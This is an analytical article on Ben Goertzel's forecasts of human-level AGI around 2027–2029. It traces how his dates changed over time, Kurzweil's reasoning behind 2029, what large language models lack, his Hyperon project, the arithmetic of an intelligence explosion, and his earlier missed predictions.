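# Ben Goertzel's forecast of human-level AGI around 2027–2029

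## What Goertzel predicted, from 2023 to 2026

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, expects human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2029, possibly as early as 2027. Human-level AGI is an AI with roughly the general range of human cognitive abilities. Goertzel expects superintelligence, an AI far above human general intelligence, to follow soon afterwards through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each generation arrives sooner or is much more capable. He has repeated the forecast in talks, interviews and articles since 2023, in slightly different words each time.

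Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University. His first AI company was Webmind. He later co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build human-level AI, and now works on its successor, OpenCog Hyperon. Hyperon combines large language models (LLMs), the text-trained neural networks at the core of ChatGPT and Claude, with logical reasoning, evolutionary learning and a shared memory. He also heads SingularityNET, a platform for running AI across many computers with no central owner, and the AGI Society, which holds an annual research conference. He is therefore trying to build the technology whose arrival he forecasts. In Liron Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a podcast debate from 2026, he said he thought he could get to AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government.

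Goertzel got the term AGI adopted, but he was not the first to use it. People often credit him with coining it, and he has claimed as much himself. According to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, Goertzel, Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) and Peter Voss were among a group looking for a title for a book that Goertzel was editing, which came out in 2005 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. He discovered afterwards that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997.

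### The Panama forecast

The best-known version of the forecast dates from 1 March 2024, when Goertzel gave the closing remarks at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he found it "quite plausible" that human-level AGI would come "within, let's say, the next three to eight years", which means between March 2027 and March 2032. He suggested 2029 or 2030 as the most likely years and said 2027 was possible. He added that a radically superhuman AGI could follow "within a few years", unless the AGI held back its own development out of conservatism. He loosely described superintelligence as an AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilisation combined. As evidence, he cited the recent progress of LLMs, his own work on Hyperon, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's projections, which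 give 2029.

He hedged this forecast. He said that nobody had "a solid knowledge" of when AGI would come, and that there were known unknowns and probably unknown unknowns. He also said he could be wrong, and that AGI might need a "quantum computer with a million qubits or something". Nobody had a quantum computer anywhere near that size in 2024, so if AGI does need one, it will probably arrive after the range he predicted.

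Little of this appeared in the headlines. Live Science's headline said "AI singularity may come in 2027", which is defensible only because the article used "singularity" to mean the arrival of human-level AGI. Kurzweil uses the word for a much larger change, which he expects in 2045. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, in Futurism, gave 2029 or 2030 as the likely years in its text, but its headline replaced AGI with superintelligence and the likely years with the earliest one. The National Pulse's *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027* also replaced "could" with "expected", and its text wrongly presented 2027 as a new prediction replacing an older one of 2029 or 2030. Felton's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (2024), in IFLScience, gave 2029 as the earliest year for AGI, although Goertzel had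 called it one of the two most likely years.

Goertzel's likeliest dates put superintelligence in the early 2030s. The Panama talk implies superintelligence by 2027 only if one takes the earliest year he allowed for human-level AGI and shortens the "few years" after it to a few months.

### Does the date move?

A forecast that is always five years away can never be proved wrong, so it matters whether Goertzel's predicted date stays the same from year to year. The record starts with his talk at the 2023 MindFest conference, which Florida Atlantic University's *Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society* lists under the title "AGI is 5 Years Away!". The notes for a podcast episode he recorded with SuperDataScience that July, *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), give a range of three to seven years. In November he gave a rare probability, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript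 of EP 211*. Rutt recalled that Goertzel had earlier put the chance of AGI within five years at about even, and Goertzel raised it to roughly 60–40. Shortly before the Panama summit, he gave the technology journalist John Koetsier the same range that he gave at the summit, in an interview titled *AGI in 3 to 8 years*.

The dates of three later interviews have to be inferred. TechRadar's is from about autumn 2024, since its photographs come from a 2024 conference in Singapore and SingularityNET was still taking applications for grants with a deadline of 1 December 2024. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel discusses the disappointment over GPT-5 and an AGI conference held the previous August, which points to late 2025. The debate with Shapira probably took place in May 2026. GPT-5.5 comes up in it, and Shapira recapped it in a live show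 that also covered OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Shapira (2026) was following up what looks like the same story on 29 May.

Goertzel (2026) published an article under his own name, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, between those last two interviews.

| Date | What he forecast for human-level AGI | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "AGI is 5 Years Away!" (title of talk) | 2028 | Florida Atlantic University |
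| 18 July 2023 | Three to seven years | 2026–2030 | SuperDataScience |
| 14 November 2023 | About 60–40 in favour within five years | More likely than not by late 2028 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| Early 2024 | "three to eight years" | 2027–2032 | Koetsier |
| 1 March 2024 | "three to eight years"; 2029 or 2030 likeliest | 2027–2032 | Live Science |
| About autumn 2024 | "three to five years" | 2027–2029 | TechRadar |
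| About late 2025 | Kurzweil's 2029, "plus or minus 2 or 3 years" | 2026–2032 | Info-Tech Research Group |
| 26 January 2026 | Best guess "2027-28"; 2026 "possible, not probable" | 2027–2028 | Goertzel |
| About May 2026 | 2029; perhaps 2027; might slip to 2032 | 2027–2032 | Shapira |

Goertzel's predicted date has hardly moved. It was 2028 in 2023 and 2029 in the spring of 2026, so it slipped by about one year over three years. The late end of his wider ranges has stayed at 2032 since early 2024.

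Goertzel's forecast has stayed steady partly because he ties it to Ray Kurzweil's. Speaking to TechRadar, Info-Tech's interviewer and Shapira, he cited Kurzweil's date of 2029 and placed his own estimate around it. That date comes from a book published in 2005 and doesn't change with new research, so its constancy is weak evidence that Goertzel keeps reassessing the question and reaching the same answer.

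The January 2026 article is the exception, and perhaps the most telling. In it, Goertzel gave 2027–28 as his own "best guess" and did not mention Kurzweil. A couple of weeks later, in CoinDesk's *The human brain's edge is fading* (2026), he gave people "a couple more years" of being better than machines at the imaginative leap into the unknown. He was discussing long-term strategy, not dating AGI, but the remark fits the earlier guess. By about May he had returned to 2029. In a conversation about how well Kurzweil's curves had held up, Shapira asked whether 2029 was still a pretty good estimate, and Goertzel said yes without qualification. He gave no reason for the change, and there may not have been one. His position in 2026 seems best read as 2028 or 2029, with 2027 a serious possibility.

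It is hard to tell how confident Goertzel is. The 60–40 of November 2023 is the only probability in the table, and it is difficult to reconcile with his Panama talk less than four months later. A 60% chance of AGI by November 2028 puts his median date, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, before that month. Yet in Panama he gave 2029 and 2030 as the most likely years. Forecasts like this usually have a long tail of late outcomes, which makes the median later than the most likely year. He may have grown more cautious over the winter, but it is more likely that he gave the 60–40 offhand, in reply to a casual question.

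Elsewhere he gives ranges without saying how confident he is in them. He told Shapira there is "some confidence interval around any estimate like that", but did not specify one. This makes the forecast hard to score, because the absence of AGI by 2033 would count much more against someone who was 95% sure it would arrive between 2027 and 2032 than against someone who was 60% sure. He is also wary of such numbers on principle, at least for catastrophe. When Shapira pressed him for the probability that AI ends in disaster, he offered "π percent" and called pinpointing the odds a fool's game.

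None of the forecasts in the table depends on a stated condition, such as a given level of funding. This differs from how Goertzel talked about AGI in the 2000s.

### What would count as human-level AGI

Goertzel has both a mathematical and an informal notion of general intelligence, and his forecast is based on the informal one. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg's mathematical approach, which scores a system by its average success over all computable tasks, with more weight on tasks that have short descriptions. The score of a system π is the sum, over every task μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where V is how well the system does at the task and K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the task. That length, and therefore the score, depends on the choice of programming language. A bigger difficulty for dating *human-level* AGI is that the formula defines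 no human-level threshold and people do terribly on this measure. Goertzel gave Info-Tech the example that he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions.

So he uses ordinary language instead. He described AGI to Koetsier as having the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day", and to Info-Tech's interviewer as the ability to generalise about as well as people can, making leaps beyond what one has learned. These standards differ slightly, because most people are less capable than a really smart human on their best day, and a system might meet one a year or two before the other. His description of superintelligence also varies, from an AI well above the human level to one significantly more intelligent than the whole human species at its best.

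He is clearer about what does not count as AGI. By Goertzel's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might qualify. Goertzel objects that a system could do this by training on all of those jobs, without being able to leap beyond its training. He had told Koetsier that AI might make 80 to 95% of jobs obsolete before AGI arrives, because most paid work repeats what somebody has done before. He told Rutt that LLMs might even pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, and still not be AGI. He gives little weight to benchmark scores. He also thinks AGI will need continual learning, which current models lack. A system with this ability keeps learning while in use without erasing what it learned before.

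That leaves generalisation beyond the training data, which is hard to test in systems trained on a large part of everything people have written. Goertzel describes LLMs as confined to a little halo around an enormous field of human knowledge, but it can be very hard for an observer to tell whether a result falls inside that halo or well beyond it. Mathematics is one example. In his January 2026 article, Goertzel predicted that AI would contribute to solving long-unsolved problems that year, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems. He listed the arrival of AGI separately, as a wild card, so on his list even solving a Clay problem would not be enough for an AI to count as AGI.

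In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society, Goertzel's own organisation, replied with a survey of the evidence, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, only a long list of proposals: the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can make coffee in a strange kitchen, a robot student test, an employment test, and ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight.

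The survey result closest to Goertzel's definition comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that a system must explore without instructions, working out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. These results are a real sign of generalisation, though only in small artificial worlds. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

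Goertzel's newsletter of 14 September, four days after the survey, suggests he thought AI was still short of human level. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* he wrote that the technology had come "close enough to human-level generality" for politicians and stock markets to start worrying about it.

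## Why he expects AGI by about 2029 and superintelligence soon after

Goertzel cited three kinds of evidence in Panama, but only Kurzweil's projections contain a date. The other two, LLMs and Hyperon, can make 2029 more or less believable, but nobody could work out the year from them. Goertzel's argument for superintelligence is separate because it assumes that AGI already exists.

### Kurzweil's extrapolation

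Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil expected roughly human-level AI by 2029 because by then the computer on a desk or in a server rack would have roughly the capability of a human brain, and software would have caught up.

Goertzel's account slightly misstates Kurzweil's forecast by merging the dates for affordable brain-scale hardware and human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have enough computing power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and devices the size of a personal computer to have it by about 2020. He expected good software models of intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. He put affordable hardware about nine years before human-level AI, so the 2029 date depends on how long the software takes.

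The hardware half is simple arithmetic. If the computing power of some class of machine doubles every d years, the time until it matches a brain is

t = d × log2(C_brain / C_now)

where C_brain is the computing power of a brain and C_now is that of the machine today. On the book's website, under the same title, Kurzweil put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the supercomputers of the time at 10^14, with computing power doubling about every year. The ratio is 100, and log2(100) is about 6.6, so supercomputers should have reached brain scale 6.6 years after 2005, around the start of 2012. Japan's K computer got there in November 2011.

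C_brain is the uncertain input. If Kurzweil's figure is 100 times too low, the machine needs another 6.6 doublings, which delays it by ten years at 18 months per doubling. The $1,000 computer that he expected in 2020 would then arrive in 2030, or in 2026 or 2027 with his own doubling time of about a year. His figure could also be too high. He noted that some estimates were 100 times lower, and if those are right, the date is earlier by the same amount. The method's best feature is that even an enormous error about the brain shifts the date by only a few years, because the date depends on the logarithm of C_brain. The nine years allowed for software could also absorb much of any delay if people wrote the software while they waited for the hardware.

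Kurzweil made no such calculation for the software, though he knew he needed the software too. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the website of the management writer Tom Peters, he said that without it "we'll just have very fast calculators". He expected to get it by reverse-engineering the brain, arguing that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. In a review of his book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the forecasting research group AI Impacts notes that he argues the software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with the hardware's, so it is unclear why the software should be ready in time. By Kurzweil's estimate, brain-scale hardware has existed since the K computer in 2011, but fifteen years later people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

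The software didn't come from brain scans either. Developers trained LLMs on the text of the internet, and Goertzel says that nobody foresaw the order in which AI would acquire its abilities. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the right year but been mostly wrong about how it would be reached. Kurzweil's test for 2029 is the Turing test, which Goertzel thinks an LLM might pass without being AGI. So Goertzel has borrowed a date for something easier than what he is forecasting.

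Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try. Goertzel answered that the curves had past investment behaviour "baked in". People invest in a technology only after it has proved itself in practice, and then they invest much more. They did this throughout the period that Kurzweil's data cover, so a curve fitted to the data already reflects it. This is a fair answer for hardware, and it is faithful to the book, in which Kurzweil treats growing investment as a reason for growth itself to speed up. It explains how he could foresee roughly how much money would go into computing without foreseeing ChatGPT. But it doesn't explain why that money should produce the right software by a particular year, and the hardware curves contain no data on that.

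### What LLMs add

Goertzel's better reply is that hardware helps people find the software. Researchers need many machines even to run the experiments that improve learning algorithms, so better software should follow better computers after some delay, as happened most obviously with LLMs.

He does not think that LLMs will turn into AGI just by getting bigger, though. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat cleverly designed ones. Goertzel accepts a weak form of this and rejects the strong form, that scale is all anyone needs. He gave Shapira a list of what LLMs lack:

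- **Grounding.** They are bad at tying their reasoning to observed reality, which is part of why they make things up.
- **Memory.** They are poor at remembering events and facts over the long term, and even at keeping track of a single long session.
- **Continual learning.** Developers train a model, freeze it, and let people use the frozen version until the next one is ready. If they went on training it, it would tend to lose what it had learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In a brain, learning and thinking go on together.
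- **Creativity.** They are derivative, and only recombine "in a shallow way" what went into them.

Companies have partly patched the first two. They attach external memory stores, and for mathematics and programming they run the LLM in a loop with a proof checker or code interpreter, which catches its mistakes. Goertzel pointed to the accidental release of the code behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed some 600,000 lines of conventional software around the LLM. He doesn't think patches will produce continual learning, and he says nobody is working on creativity because there is so much money to make without it.

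In early 2025, most experts shared his doubts about scale. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in its report *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

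The survey supports Goertzel's view of LLMs, but that view creates a problem for his forecast. If LLMs cannot reach AGI without other components, their rapid progress is weak evidence about when those components will be ready. He replies that the ideas already exist in older AI research and that the remaining work is to combine them, with the LLM as "an amazing knowledge oracle" plugged into the system's main loop. That may be true of memory and grounding. It is less clearly true of continual learning, because he also told Shapira that catastrophic forgetting calls for better fundamental learning algorithms. Someone would still have to invent those, which could happen next month or as late as 2040.

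Recent mathematical results challenge Goertzel's complaint about creativity more than his other complaints. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes AI producing hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades, and solving the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Goertzel had predicted in January that something like this might happen in 2026, so it should not have surprised him, but "shallow" is the wrong word for this work.

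"Recombine" may be the right word. Patel attributes the results to great persistence and a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Goertzel could say that he was right about how LLMs work and wrong only about how far that could take them. That is a large concession, but it makes his date more plausible. Patel argues that AI research needs new theory much less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly cares whether a new method improves its models. If recombination can settle a Millennium Prize problem, it might also be enough to find the learning algorithm that Goertzel thinks is missing.

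His complaint about continual learning has held up better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He has argued for some time that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. Unlike a new human editor, a frozen model doesn't get better over a few weeks of corrections, however good it was on the first day.

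### Hyperon: evidence or plan?

Hyperon is Goertzel's attempt to supply the missing parts. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe a system that keeps the principles of the earlier OpenCog but is redesigned from the ground up, largely to run at greater scale.

At its centre is a shared memory, the Atomspace, a network of small items called atoms that represent concepts, facts, goals and the relations between them. The other parts all read from it and write to it. An LLM might read a manual and store its claims as atoms. A logical reasoner could then compare those claims with what the system has observed and lower its confidence in those that don't match. If the system had no good way to do some task, an evolutionary learner could generate many small programs, repeatedly select and vary the best ones, and store the winner where the reasoner could use it. Goertzel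 is betting that each method will help the others with problems they can't solve alone.

MeTTa is the system's programming language. A MeTTa program itself consists of atoms in the shared memory, so the system can examine and rewrite its own code with the methods it uses on any other knowledge. This would give an AGI a convenient way to improve itself. The design is also appealing as an answer to catastrophic forgetting, since a new fact can be added as a new atom without disturbing the old ones.

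In October 2023, Goertzel and his colleagues called Hyperon "in-progress" software with a "tentative" roadmap, and they titled one section of their paper "Potential Early Demonstrations and Applications". When Goertzel cited Hyperon as evidence in Panama four months later, Live Science reported that MeTTa was still forthcoming. He told Shapira in 2026 that his team and others had long since prototyped all the abilities that LLMs lack. A prototype is evidence that something can be built on a small scale, but using Hyperon to support a 2029 date would require results on some hard task that improved at a measurable rate. In Panama, Goertzel instead presented a plan consisting of a design, the software around it and a language.

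It may be a good plan. Companies now surround their LLMs with memory stores, proof checkers and symbolic code, roughly as Goertzel has long recommended, though without Hyperon. When his first experiments with self-organising programs led nowhere in the early 1990s, he wondered whether they were too small or whether the approach was fundamentally flawed. With Hyperon, he is betting that they were too small. Nobody can rule out a fundamental flaw until Hyperon runs at scale, and OpenCog's failure to keep to its schedule is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

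Goertzel's forecast could come true without Hyperon. He told Shapira that reaching AGI through bigger LLMs would fit Kurzweil's scheme just as well as reaching it through integration. This makes the forecast more robust, but it also means that Hyperon adds very little to it.

### From AGI to superintelligence

In 2024 Goertzel expected a radically superhuman AGI "within a few years" of a human-level one. In 2026 he gave Shapira a similar timeline but split the jump into two stages. He expected a massive increase in capability within six to 12 months, making the AI significantly superhuman, and a "way superhuman" AI after another one or two years. Together the stages would take between a year and a half and three years.

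In the first stage, an AGI as good as human engineers could read and rewrite its own software, and Goertzel thinks it could become 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same machines. He finds this plausible because ordinary software, such as the many layers of a Linux system, is far from optimal. Meanwhile, the AGI would adjust existing chip factories to make chips better suited to AGI, for a gain of "another couple orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundredfold.

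Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or about 10 to 13 doublings. At Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year, they would take until about 2040, close to his 2045 date for the singularity. Goertzel expects them to take three years at most. He thinks Kurzweil underestimated how fast growth would be once AGI exists, and has told him so.

A hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a system think 100 times faster or run 100 copies of itself, but it doesn't necessarily make the system much more intelligent. Goertzel doesn't argue in any detail that it would. The idea isn't far-fetched, though, since 100 first-rate engineers for the price of one would already be superhuman as a team.

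Goertzel said the first stage would take six to 12 months instead of one week only because the AGI might be cautious about upgrading itself, as he would be if he could open his own head and improve his brain with a soldering iron. A race between an American AI and a Chinese one could remove that caution, which is one reason he fears such a race.

Other people see limits that would hold back even a reckless AGI. AI research takes both thinking and experiments, and the experiments need computing power. Human-level AGI would make thinking plentiful without adding any chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AIs with a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data could keep improving themselves through many orders of magnitude. He gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while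 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. Erdil's doubt only partly applies to Goertzel, whose argument starts from an existing AGI and needs just one or two orders of magnitude of improvement from software.

How much the shortage of experiments would matter depends on how well thinking can replace them. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the amount of thinking, with both set to 1 today. If the two count equally, the pace of progress is

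(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that each input is of limited use without the other. Now let L grow without limit while K stays at 1. The term L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. When ρ is −0.2 the ceiling is 32, in line with the speed-up of about 30 that the research organisation Forethought gives in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The table applies this to Goertzel's first stage, on the assumption, made only for illustration, that software efficiency now doubles once a year.

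| ρ | Maximum speed-up | Time for a 10-fold gain | Time for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times | About 1 month | About 2½ months |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| −1 | 2 times | 20 months | 40 months |

If ρ is −0.2, Goertzel's estimate of six to 12 months looks cautious. At −0.5, the tenfold gain could happen within that period but the hundredfold gain could not, and at −1 neither could. Nobody knows the right value, and Forethought quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate.

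There are arguments for both ends of the table. Better thinking can replace some experiments, because a good researcher designs them carefully and skips the ones that would teach little. But some of the most valuable ideas in AI, including the transformer (the design behind LLMs), bring benefits only at large scale. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by Forethought's James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses what this would mean for automated researchers with small budgets for experiments, who could easily test the next transformer on a small model and discard it.

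Physical limits constrain the chip stage more. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could run its own mines, factories and chip plants without human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Goertzel's forecast requires less than this, since people could keep working in the plants an AGI redesigned. But an advanced chip takes roughly three months to go through a factory, so even a brilliant designer would get only four to eight successive attempts in the one or two years Goertzel allows. A hundredfold gain from so few attempts is much harder to believe than a tenfold gain from better software.

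## His earlier forecasts and what happened

Goertzel has been forecasting thinking machines since the 1990s, so several of his deadlines have already passed. Most of those forecasts were about software he was building himself, and most depended on funding, which makes his record harder to judge than a list of missed dates would suggest.

### Webmind and the first "baby"

Goertzel's oldest promise was due within months. A critic's blog post, *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008), quotes him as saying that the public would be able to see a prototype of WebMind on his website in mid-1997. It is unclear whether anyone saw one that summer, but the company he founded to build the full system was behind schedule for the next three years.

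Goertzel (2001) explains why in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an unusually frank essay he wrote a week after the company closed on 2 April 2001. In 1999 the modules for reasoning, language and learning began to work together, and real intelligence seemed to him "just around the corner". Then the growing complexity of the parts overwhelmed the code, and the team rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 they had written nearly all the code for what Goertzel considered a complete design of a mind, and he again thought they were almost done. The version they finished in early 2001 ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, and its hundreds of interacting settings were very hard to tune. He still described it as a three-quarters finished thinking machine.

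Both times he had finished a design and mistakenly believed the mind itself was nearly finished. He still had to make the system fast enough to learn, and doing that would have shown whether the design was any good.

In his next forecast, made the same month, Goertzel (2001) said in *Webmind* that with funding the team could complete a first version in nine to 24 months. He expected it to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", but thought a version competitive with people might follow within a couple of years and a dramatically smarter one a few years after that. Together, these estimates imply human-level AI in about 2004 or 2005 and superintelligence by about the end of that decade.

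He also said the first version should converse in simple English, learn its users' preferences, write up its discoveries, exchange knowledge with other copies, report on its own state and predict economic data from numbers and news. Today's LLMs can do most of this, but Goertzel doesn't count them as AGI.

About two months later, the team said on the website of their new non-profit, the Real AI Institute, that they believed they could launch "a baby digital mind" by the end of March 2002. They said the only obstacle was covering their living expenses, and asked for $500,000 in donations by the end of August 2001 to support two scientists in the United States and 12 engineers and scientists in Brazil for a year.

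The team's own figures implied a later date, about October 2002. They had rebuilt about a third of the core AI in two months, so the rest would take four more months if the pace held. That would bring them back to where Webmind had stopped, three-quarters of the way to the goal. They had taken about three years to get that far the first time, so the last quarter would take another year at the old pace. Less than half of the old AI staff remained.

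There was no baby Webmind by March 2002. The date depended on donations, so a shortfall would be a fair excuse. Eight years later, Goertzel was still looking for money to build something similar.

### "If we really, really try"

By 2006 he had lengthened the timescale and made the condition vaguer. That year he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He updated it for the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI, and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the new title as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". At the 2009 summit, according to The New Atlantis (2009), he said he had seven years left. All three versions point to 2016. In 2007 he guessed that a slower route, copying the human brain, would take until around 2040.

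In 2026, when Shapira asked him about the ten-year talk, Goertzel remembered its title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He gave several talks in those years, and one of them may have had that title. But in the titles on record he promised a positive singularity, which is far more than human-level AGI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise judging a prediction only by what its author wrote at the time, because people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct. By that rule, Goertzel should be judged on his claim of a singularity by 2016.

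Goertzel's countdown is odd because "ten years if we really try" should mean ten years from when the trying starts. He now says it didn't start until ChatGPT, so in 2009 his forecast should still have been ten years.

### What other AGI researchers expected in 2009

That same year Goertzel found out how far his colleagues agreed with him. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. (Ted Goertzel, the third author, is Ben's father.) Eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or IT organisations, two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a patent attorney. All but four did AI research.

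The survey asked when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grader, do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond the human level. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Individual answers varied widely. According to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary by destinyland on the technology site Slashdot, seven people expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and five expected superhuman AI along with it. In 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow, as Dwarkesh Patel describes. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the solution is arguably work of that quality, so those seven already have a good case that they were right.

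AI Impacts notes that people who attend a conference on building AGI, such as AGI-09, probably expect it sooner than other experts do. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not focus on AGI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Yet even the AGI-09 attendees gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, 24 years later than Goertzel's date of 2016.

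The experts were answering for normal levels of funding, whereas Goertzel's date assumed a great effort. But when the survey asked them to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research (or $1 billion for some, because of a typo), their dates moved by only a few years. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, which money wouldn't bring. Several thought that massive funding would slow progress by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), adds that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating the money on a few approaches. At least one respondent disagreed, writing in a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) that $2–4 billion over ten years would almost certainly be enough.

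If the majority were right, a lack of effort could explain a delay of a few years, but hardly the 13 years between 2016 and 2029. Later events fit Goertzel's view better. Companies have invested heavily in AI and progress has sped up, although better computers would have helped anyway.

### The OpenCog roadmap and the second "baby"

In an October 2010 blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel wrote that he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine" that would run on the computers of the day. He said he lacked only the money to build a "virtual toddler" from it, but added that he could be wrong or deluding himself.

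OpenCog's 2011 roadmap forecast "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021 and advanced self-improvement in 2021–2023. One of the project's developers said that the design needed no major conceptual breakthroughs, but that the timing depended on funding, among other things, and might slip by years. He thought AGI was unlikely to take more than 20 years with adequate funding, a much looser forecast than the roadmap's because it allowed for AGI as late as about 2030.

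In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) described another route, in which a single system would learn to control game characters and robots, study genomes, hold conversations, prove theorems and write programs. They acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating how long this would take, but projected that it could "potentially be completed in a decade or less".

OpenCog didn't reach human level. AI did become very good at conversation, proving theorems and programming, but mostly through LLMs, which have a quite different design. Goertzel's group has since rebuilt OpenCog as Hyperon. Hyperon needs greater scale, and Goertzel told Shapira that even the search for better learning algorithms takes many machines. Both points are hard to reconcile with the claim that a recipe for human-level AI was ready in 2010 and would work on existing computers.

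In February 2024, shortly before the Panama summit, Goertzel said that a "baby AGI" could be running in early 2025. No AGI had arrived by then by his own standards. But a "baby AGI" might fall well short of those standards, and without a list of abilities like the one from 2001, almost any working prototype could qualify.

The table shows how far away human-level AI was in his main forecasts.

| Forecast made | Human-level AI by | Years ahead |
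|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 2004–2005 | 3–4 |
| 2006 | 2016 at the latest | 10 |
| 2011 | 2019–2021 | 8–10 |
| 2014 | 2024 or earlier | Up to 10 |
| 2026 | 2029 | 3 |

In 2001 Goertzel predicted human-level AI in three or four years, and he now predicts it in three, so his date has moved back about 25 years in 25 years. Nearly all of that shift happened before 2023. The forecasts in the table also aren't quite equivalent, because those he made in 2001, 2011 and 2014 depended on his own project succeeding, whereas AGI built by anyone would make the 2029 forecast correct.

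### How to score a forecast with an "if" in it

A conditional forecast can be judged right or wrong only if its condition is met. If someone says that AGI will arrive by 2016 given a huge effort, and nobody makes the effort, the absence of AGI in 2016 doesn't count for or against the forecast. Armstrong and colleagues put many AI forecasts in a similar category, which they call plans, where the forecaster claims that a plan will achieve its goal if somebody carries it out.

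On this scoring, the ten-year claim is void. Goertzel told Shapira that the species "certainly didn't" try, because the people who controlled the resources weren't interested until ChatGPT startled them. Shapira gave him a point for this, and Goertzel does seem to be right about the funding.

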